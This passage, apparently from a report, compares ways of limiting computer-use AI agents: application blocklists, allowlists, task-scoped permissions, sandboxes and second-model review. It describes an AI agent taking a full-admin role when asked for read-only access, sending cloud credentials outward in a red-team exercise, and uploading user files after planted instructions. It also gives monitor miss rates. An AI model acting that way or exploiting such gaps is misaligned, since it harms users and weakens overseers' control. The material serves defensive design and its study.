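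The pattern of refusals in China also suggests more than one motive. Three quarters of the 151 applications belong to the business networks of four companies: Tencent, Alibaba, the video company Kuaishou and the delivery company Meituan. The applications range from payment services to maps and shared documents, which pose very different risks. Some of the companies also have AI assistants that compete with Doubao. A company concerned only about security could have used the protocol to refuse payments in one application and allow searches in another. But a blanket refusal is easier to administer and may be a sensible first response to an unfamiliar agent.

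The AI chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi are also on the list, though neither is mainly a place to spend money. In *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, 吕 (2026) sees their refusal as a sign of competition over who controls access to users. Game makers have a better reason to refuse, because using a program to play for the user may be cheating.

Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the Doubao phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". That seems to fit the dispute over chatbots and shopping, but it fits banks less well, because they would have good reason to be careful even if ByteDance didn't threaten their business. ByteDance's list doesn't include the app owners' reasons, so most of this has to be inferred from what the owners do.

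The motive affects which alternative would help users. An owner worried about security might accept an agent that can only read or that leaves payment to the customer, while one worried about advertising might want a fee. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist quoted by SMU, the Singapore university where he works, expects that compromises between agents and applications will be needed, such as paid interfaces and shared revenue.

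### The maker of the operating system

The operating system's maker controls the permissions that every agent depends on. It can see which program is capturing the screen or simulating input, but it usually doesn't know what the user asked the agent to do. It wants its devices to be secure and attractive to buyers, and it may have its own assistant to promote.

Caixin Global (2025) explains that ByteDance needed a phone maker's authorisation because its assistant requires deep access to the device. ZTE agreed, and the first phone sold out immediately. Varakantham was surprised that ZTE had granted such broad permissions without the app developers' consent. ZTE could have prevented the dispute by withholding the permissions, but then it would have had no AI phone to sell.

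This power is rather blunt on a Mac, where Apple's permissions don't distinguish between applications. An operating system could enforce the user's list itself, so that a flaw in the agent's software didn't remove the protection. It could also identify for applications whether a click came from a person or an agent. That would make it easier for banks and shops to recognise agents, but also to refuse them all, so vendors of agents might not welcome the change.

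### Courts, laws and official guidance

Public authorities can bind all the other parties, but they know least about any particular application and usually act after a dispute has begun. Smith noted that there was almost no case law on who is responsible for what an AI agent does. Authorities also have broader aims than the businesses involved. When the court overturned the injunction against Perplexity, it considered consumer choice and the development of a new technology, as well as the harm to Amazon.

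A law can change a list without naming any application. HIPAA, the 1996 US law on the privacy of medical records, long predates computer-use agents, but Anthropic turns its Chrome extension off by default for organisations that have enabled HIPAA on their accounts. If an administrator turns the extension on, Claude can't open any site until the administrator allows particular sites or changes the default, so the ordinary blocklist in effect becomes an allowlist. Anthropic still recommends against using the extension on pages with regulated data, and its HIPAA agreement with the organisation doesn't cover the extension.

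Official guidance has less force. Both David C's advice at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA's stricter guidance for industrial plants set out principles but leave the people who design or run a system to decide which applications those principles exclude.

An authority can also limit an owner's right to refuse. Under EU payment law, for example, a bank needs a justified reason to shut out a licensed payment service. Lawmakers could give similar protection to agents that identify themselves and accept liability, making it harder for a company to use security as an excuse to exclude a competitor.

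The official at the Chinese city bank wants common standards for agents that operate applications through the screen. The standards would cover permissions, data use and warnings to users, and would require a person to confirm high-risk actions such as payments. If an agent tried to press a payment button, the system would require a biometric check.

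## Whether a list of forbidden applications is the right safeguard

Vendors, employers and application owners mostly express their decisions as lists. The usual argument for a list is that it is simple, people can check it, and it works even when an attacker has deceived the model. These claims are largely true, but they support some kinds of list much better than others.

### The case for lists

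*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists keeping the protection mechanism small and simple among its design principles for secure systems. A list of forbidden applications fits this principle well, because the software only has to compare an application's identity with the entries. A user who has never heard of prompt injection can add a banking application in a few seconds. The effects of the list are harder to understand, however. A user can read every entry without realising that an allowed mail program can open a blocked browser.

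Anyone can test an entry on the list by asking the agent to open that application. Checking an application against the list gives the same result every time, so one refusal is good evidence that the agent will be blocked again. A safeguard that relies on a model's judgement needs far more testing. But asking the agent to open an application tests only the direct route to it, and users can't easily test entries that the vendor keeps secret.

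The most important claim is that a list still works when the model is wrong. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful request. Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 repetitions. Defences in the model are meant to catch actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user had made the request. Limits on which files Claude could read and where it could send data would have stopped the theft.

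Christodorescu and colleagues make a similar argument from theory. They think it may be impossible to build provable defences on a component as unpredictable as a model.

This is a good argument for limits that ordinary software enforces, but a blocklist of applications is only one such limit. A blocklist would not have prevented the theft in Anthropic's exercise, because the employee intended to use Claude Code. The effective limits there were on files and network addresses.

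### What a blocklist leaves out

Saltzer and Schroeder also advise designers to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", a principle they call fail-safe defaults. They argue, in a passage reprinted on Shostack + Friends Blog, that some things in a large system will get too little thought, so refusing access by default is safer. Disk tools are an example, since none of the vendors' published rules specifically forbids them.

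Omissions are also easier to notice in an allowlist than in a blocklist. If a user forgets to allow the calendar, the agent fails the first time it needs the calendar, and the user can add it. But a user who forgets to block the backup program sees nothing wrong until the agent deletes the backups.

In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, Ranum (2005) calls blocklisting "enumerating badness". Antivirus programs at the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had installed about 30 legitimate applications. Ranum argued that it would be far easier to list the 30 and let nothing else run. Ranum also persuaded a client with a banking website to accept only requests that matched a complete list of correctly formed addresses, instead of trying to recognise attacks.

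Ranum's argument is weaker for desktop applications, because an agent's blocklist covers legitimate programs on one computer, while an antivirus list has to keep up with new malware. A user with 50 programs could classify all of them in an evening, and a blocklist and an allowlist would then have the same effect until the user installed another program. The argument applies better to websites, because nobody can classify them all and a new payment page can appear at any time.

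Gaps in a list of forbidden applications may become more serious as models improve. Anthropic says more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting round limits that nobody thought to write down.

Claude and Codex normally ask the user before they use an application that isn't on the blocklist, so forgetting to list an application doesn't automatically give them access to it. But its protection then depends on how the user answers the prompt.

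### How an allowlist can fail

Each entry in an allowlist permits everything the agent can do through that application or site. Cowork's network allowlist had to include Anthropic's own service, because the product can't work without it. An outsider reported that an attacker could use planted instructions to make Claude upload a user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The software allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the session token issued to that user's copy of Cowork, and it recommends treating an allowlist entry as a grant of every function behind it.

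Refusing access isn't always safe, either. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle* that denying access by default may no longer be sufficient for connected devices, cars and planes. Milder versions of the problem occur in office work. Suppose an agent switching a traveller's hotel booking cancels the first room before discovering that the second hotel's website isn't on the allowlist. The traveller now has nowhere to stay. The agent's software could prevent this by checking before the task starts that the agent may use every site it needs.

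OpenAI's Codex uses a short blocklist for desktop applications and an allowlist for the sites its commands can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that network access for commands is off by default. If the user turns it on together with OpenAI's network filter, commands can reach only the outside sites the user allows. The difference makes sense because a programming task usually needs a few predictable sites, while a desktop user may want help with any program they own. However, the user can add a single entry that permits every public site, which in effect turns the allowlist into a blocklist.

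### What strict limits cost

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much useful work an agent loses under strict rules. Their August 2026 study covered 12 coding agents, each a particular model with its own software, and gave them 89 tasks to do by typing commands. Every agent tried each task three times at each of three levels of restriction:

- **Open:** the agent had administrator rights, an unrestricted network and a writable file system.
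- **No administrator rights:** the agent ran as an ordinary user, with the network and files still open.
- **Strict:** the agent could reach only 205 internet domains and write only to a few folders, and had no way to regain administrator rights.

Under the strict rules, all 12 agents' success rates fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and their average cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest rise in cost. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate, while its cost rose by only 21%. The drops in success rate are slightly overstated, because the automatic marking rejected some valid solutions under the strict rules.

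Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the rules prohibited. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights caused most of that drop, reducing success to 66.9% on its own. The allowlist and the other strict measures together lowered it by only another 1.8 points, although the study doesn't show how much the allowlist alone would have lowered it.

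The allowlist did little harm partly because the agents could find substitutes. The benchmark's solutions used 30 domains, and Davidovich and colleagues left 21 of them off the list. Those omissions alone made only one task impossible, since permitted sites offered equivalent material for the others. The same flexibility makes it harder to keep an agent away from some material by blocking one source of it.

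The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna to run two of the tasks 100 times under both the open and the strict rules, and the median cost roughly tripled under the strict rules. Almost all of the increase came from the agent building replacements for things it couldn't reach. The agents rarely stopped early when they met a restriction. Most of the extra failures were runs that ran out of time or ended with a wrong solution.

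Nobody had told the agents about the rules, so they discovered each limit by failing. An agent that could read its own allowlist might waste less effort. A computer-use agent might fail more tasks than these agents did, because building a substitute for a blocked application is harder than building one for a missing software package. The study measured only how much the restrictions hindered the agents, not how much harm the restrictions would prevent.

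### One application with many uses

An application is often too large a unit to allow or forbid. A browser may have a bank open in one tab and a recipe in another, so blocking the browser to protect the bank account also keeps the agent from reading the recipe. Listing websites instead of applications helps, but the same problem occurs within a site. An online mailbox may contain both a newsletter that the user wants summarised and a password reset link that the agent should never open.

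Some applications have a single purpose. A user who blocks a backup program gives up very little, and a more precise rule would add complexity for almost no benefit. When an application has several uses, users can also separate them themselves, for example by banking in one browser and letting the agent use another where they have never signed in to the bank.

These replies help less with mail programs, file managers and ordinary browsers, which are among the applications people most want an agent to use.

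### Users who switch protections off

If a block gets in the way too often, users may turn it off along with protections they still need. Many Claude Code users already avoid interruptions. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active users of the terminal version had written rules approving certain shell commands in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to let Claude run almost anything.

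These users were avoiding prompts, which interrupt everyone, often many times a day. A block on disk tools affects only the few people who want an agent to use one. The objection is therefore much stronger against blocking a browser than against blocking a backup program.

Vendors could also let users lift one block for one task, so that users have less reason to switch off every block. To limit the damage from broad rules, Anthropic has Claude Code ignore the user's broadest advance approvals while it is in automatic mode, where a second model reviews actions.

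### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and by August the rate was 97%. Most commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. When Claude presents whole plans for approval, users reject 39% of them.

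Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence, because every tester saw a dangerous command. Fatigue may explain why they rejected fewer of these commands in longer sessions, but even early in a session they rejected only about 17%. Many may not have recognised the danger. They were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would have done them less harm than on their own projects.

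Human review would have added little to Anthropic's automated check in this experiment. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of those.

One answer is to ask for approval less often. A sandbox limits the effects of routine actions, so it can permit them without a prompt, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this reduced prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Another is to ask about the task the agent intends to carry out, since the high rejection rate for plans suggests that people think harder about an agent's intentions than about a single command. A prompt such as "Read this invoice and prepare one payment to the plumber" might get more attention than "Allow Claude to use the browser?"

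### Access to chosen websites for each task

Chrome uses origin sets to try to limit Gemini to the websites a task requires. An origin is roughly one website, and browsers already use origins to stop one site from reading another's data. An agent that works across many signed-in sites could undo that separation by carrying information between them.

In the full design that Parker describes, with its separate read-only set, a request to buy the ingredients for a recipe would work like this:

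1. The model that plans the task proposes the recipe site and a grocery shop.
2. A separate gating function checks whether each site is relevant. It makes the recipe site read-only and lets the agent both read and act on the shop's site.
3. Chrome removes material from other origins, such as an advertisement embedded in the recipe page, before the model sees the page.
4. If the model wants to visit another site, the gating function has to approve it first. Chrome also checks the new site if a page redirects the agent by itself.

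If text on the recipe page manipulates the agent, the agent still can't open the user's bank website. It can pass information only to the shop, so an attacker with another website receives none of it. Chrome also lets the model write only known public web addresses, because an invented address could carry private information out of the browser.

The gating function uses a model to judge relevance, so it can make mistakes. The sets also don't separate actions on the same website. If the task involves a bank, the agent can use the bank's transfer page as well as its statements, so Chrome has to rely on the critic and the user's confirmation.

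Parker gives no figures for how often attacks succeed or tasks are completed, so the design is hard to compare with the alternatives. Google tests it with automated attacks and pays up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate serious breaches.

### Permissions on contents and actions

AC4A, the research system that checks whether the user has granted the permissions an action needs, can allow access to some parts of an application and block others. On a web page, it uses a file that links parts of the page to the data they show or change. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A puts a dark box over anything the agent doesn't have permission for.

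Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this with Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. After they gave an agent permission to read the calendar for June 2026, it could see June but not July, and it couldn't add an event to either month. With permission to read flights on Expedia, it could search but not book. They then allowed it to book one particular flight, but it still couldn't read the credit card details until they allowed that too.

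A blocklist can't make any of these distinctions. But the demonstration shows only that AC4A can enforce the permissions it receives. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests deliberately, and they don't report attack success rates, task completion rates or delays.

The connecting files are the main practical difficulty. The researchers wrote one for Outlook without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the site could make it inaccurate. AC4A also has the same weakness as a blocklist, because it leaves visible any part of a web page that the file doesn't mention. A file that isn't kept up to date could therefore expose what it should hide.

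The system has other gaps that matter for payments. It can't easily express a rule such as "allow checkout below $200", and permissions last until the user removes them. An agent allowed to change one event on a certain date could later delete another event on that date.

### Rules that depend on the user's purpose

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CSAgent, which applies different rules to the same action depending on why the user wants it. If the user asks the agent to clear temporary files, it may delete a file only if the file is old enough and in a temporary folder. If the user asks it to delete a particular file, the request must name that file. If the user asks it to organise a folder, a recent backup must exist before any mass deletion.

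Developers prepare these rules in advance with help from a language model. When a task begins, another model identifies the user's purpose from the request, and CSAgent checks each action against the matching rules. These checks use facts from trusted sources, such as the user's request and the operating system, so text on a malicious page shouldn't affect the checks.

CSAgent can also apply such rules to clicks. It reads the structure of the screen, finds the button at the agent's chosen coordinates and looks up what that button does. But it needs the application's source code to prepare the rules automatically, and the researchers tested this only on Android apps.

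Gong and colleagues compared CSAgent with an unprotected agent and with an agent for which a model wrote new rules before each action. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks with prompt injections, they ran actual attacks. On AgentBench and AndroidWorld, they instead paired users' requests with actions that didn't match and counted how many of those actions the system allowed.

| Test | Measure | Unprotected | Rules written before each action | CSAgent |
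| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| **AgentDojo** | Successful attacks | 47.18% | 4.82% | 1.97% |
| **AgentDojo** | Original tasks completed under attack | 53.75% | 33.21% | 35.48% |
| **AgentBench** (typed commands) | Mismatched actions allowed | – | 1.00% | 0.11% |
| **AndroidWorld** (screen control) | Mismatched actions allowed | – | 5.09% | 1.21% |

The AgentDojo results are strong evidence that such rules stop attacks, but under attack the agent also completed about a third fewer of its tasks with CSAgent than without it. Many of those tasks required information from email or the web, which the researchers had classified as untrusted, so CSAgent blocked the related actions. The researchers ended each task at the first block, whereas a real user could have approved some of those actions and let the agent continue.

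The AndroidWorld result is weaker evidence about computer-use agents. AndroidWorld was the only test that involved controlling a screen, and the researchers supplied the bad actions themselves instead of trying to manipulate a working agent. They report that CSAgent blocked every bad action on AgentBench and AndroidWorld after they revised its rules, but this is less impressive because they made the revisions in response to those tests.

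CSAgent made tasks take 48% longer on AgentDojo and less than 5% longer on the other two tests. Gong and colleagues report an average delay of 6.83%, which appears to be a geometric mean, since an ordinary average would be at least 16%. CSAgent also used about a third more tokens, the units of text by which model vendors charge.

### A separate machine or account

Isolation limits what an agent can reach without requiring anyone to judge each action. The first version of Cowork ran Claude inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. Claude could see the folder the user had chosen, but not the rest of the computer, and the user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. Cowork also lets the user make a folder read-only, or allow Claude to change files but not delete them.

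If a list of forbidden applications omits the backup program, the agent can still use it. A virtual machine contains no backup program unless someone installs one, so running the agent there excludes programs by default, as an allowlist does, without anyone having to name every permitted item. A separate account, such as the one Microsoft gives Copilot Actions, gives weaker protection of the same kind.

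Isolation doesn't protect whatever the user puts inside the virtual machine. Claude could still damage files in the chosen folder, and the uploads to an attacker's account happened even though the virtual machine worked as designed. Isolation also prevents a company's security software from monitoring the agent. Anthropic lets administrators collect records afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

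If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether, so Anthropic moved the part that directs Claude outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. Anthropic describes sandboxing in general as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

### Review by a second model

A second model can judge an action that no list anticipated. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Claude was allowed to assign roles, so a list of forbidden tools would not have stopped it. The second model compared the request with the role and blocked the action.

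In Claude Code's automatic mode, a check reviews Claude's actions before they run. If it blocks an action, Claude can look for a safer method or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. OpenAI offers a similar reviewer for Codex, but it looks only at actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

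To test the check, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of them at first, and improvements reduced that to 7%. Among the attacks Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to attacks Anthropic had studied.

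Data from ordinary use support the same conclusion but are less reliable. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. A model graded the harm, and the two groups may have differed in other ways because users chose their own mode.

A 7% miss rate is too high for this check to be the only protection for a company's backups. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. But a list and a second model can work together. In Claude Code, the user's written rules apply before the check, so the check can't approve something the user has prohibited. The second model then checks the many actions that no rule covers.

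This combination may soon be common outside programming. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans.

### Paying an emailed invoice

Suppose a user has accepted a plumber's quote for £480 and asks a computer-use agent to pay the invoice, which has arrived by email. The plumber's account is already among the saved payees at the user's bank. The agent could work under any of these arrangements:

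- **Blocklist:** The user has blocked the bank's desktop application, the password manager and the terminal. The agent has approval to use the mail program and the browser.
- **Allowlist:** The agent can use the mail program, a PDF viewer and the bank's website, but nothing else.
- **Task-based access:** The agent can read this email and its attachment. On the bank's website, it can prepare one payment of up to £480 to the saved account, and the user presses the final button.

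| What happens | Blocklist | Allowlist | Task-based access |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| **The invoice is genuine** | The agent can pay through the bank's website | The agent can pay | The agent prepares the payment and the user confirms it |
| **Text in another email directs the agent to an unfamiliar payment page** | The agent can open the page and may pay there | The page is unavailable | The agent can't read the other email or open the page |
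| **A fraudster sends a false invoice with a different account number** | The agent may pay the fraudster | The agent may pay the fraudster | The software refuses the new account |
| **The agent types £4,800** | Nothing in the list prevents it | Nothing in the list prevents it | The software refuses the amount |
| **The plumber has really changed banks** | The agent can pay | The agent can pay | The user has to add the new account |
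| **The email links to an invoice on another website** | The agent can open it | The user has to add the site | The user has to extend the agent's access |

The blocklist doesn't achieve its main purpose here, because the agent can reach the bank through the browser. If the user blocked the bank's website too, the agent could read the invoice and report the details, but the user would have to make the payment. The agent could still use the unfamiliar payment page, which nobody had thought to list.

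The allowlist blocks that page but doesn't prevent mistakes or fraud on the permitted sites. It only checks which site the agent opens, so it can't distinguish a payment to a fraudster from a payment to the plumber.

Task-based access stops the most, but only if its limits come from a trustworthy source. The false invoice fails because the account number comes from the bank's saved payees and the maximum payment comes from the quote. If the software took both from the email, it would allow the agent to pay the fraudster. User approval protects less well against this fraud, since a convincing invoice can fool a person too.

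None of the systems described here fully provides this arrangement. Chrome can confine the agent to relevant websites, and Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, says the agent stops before submitting a financial transaction. But Chrome's origin sets don't distinguish one payee from another. If someone had prepared the necessary file for the mail site, AC4A could restrict the agent to one message, but it has no simple way to set the £480 limit. CSAgent could check both the payee and the amount. If it treated email as untrusted, as it did in the tests, it would probably also ask the user to confirm, which would be reasonable for a payment.

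The narrow limits also take time to set up. For a single £480 bill, it may be quicker to pay by hand after the agent has read the invoice. A firm that pays forty suppliers every month would gain more, because it could reuse its saved accounts and take the limits from its purchase orders.
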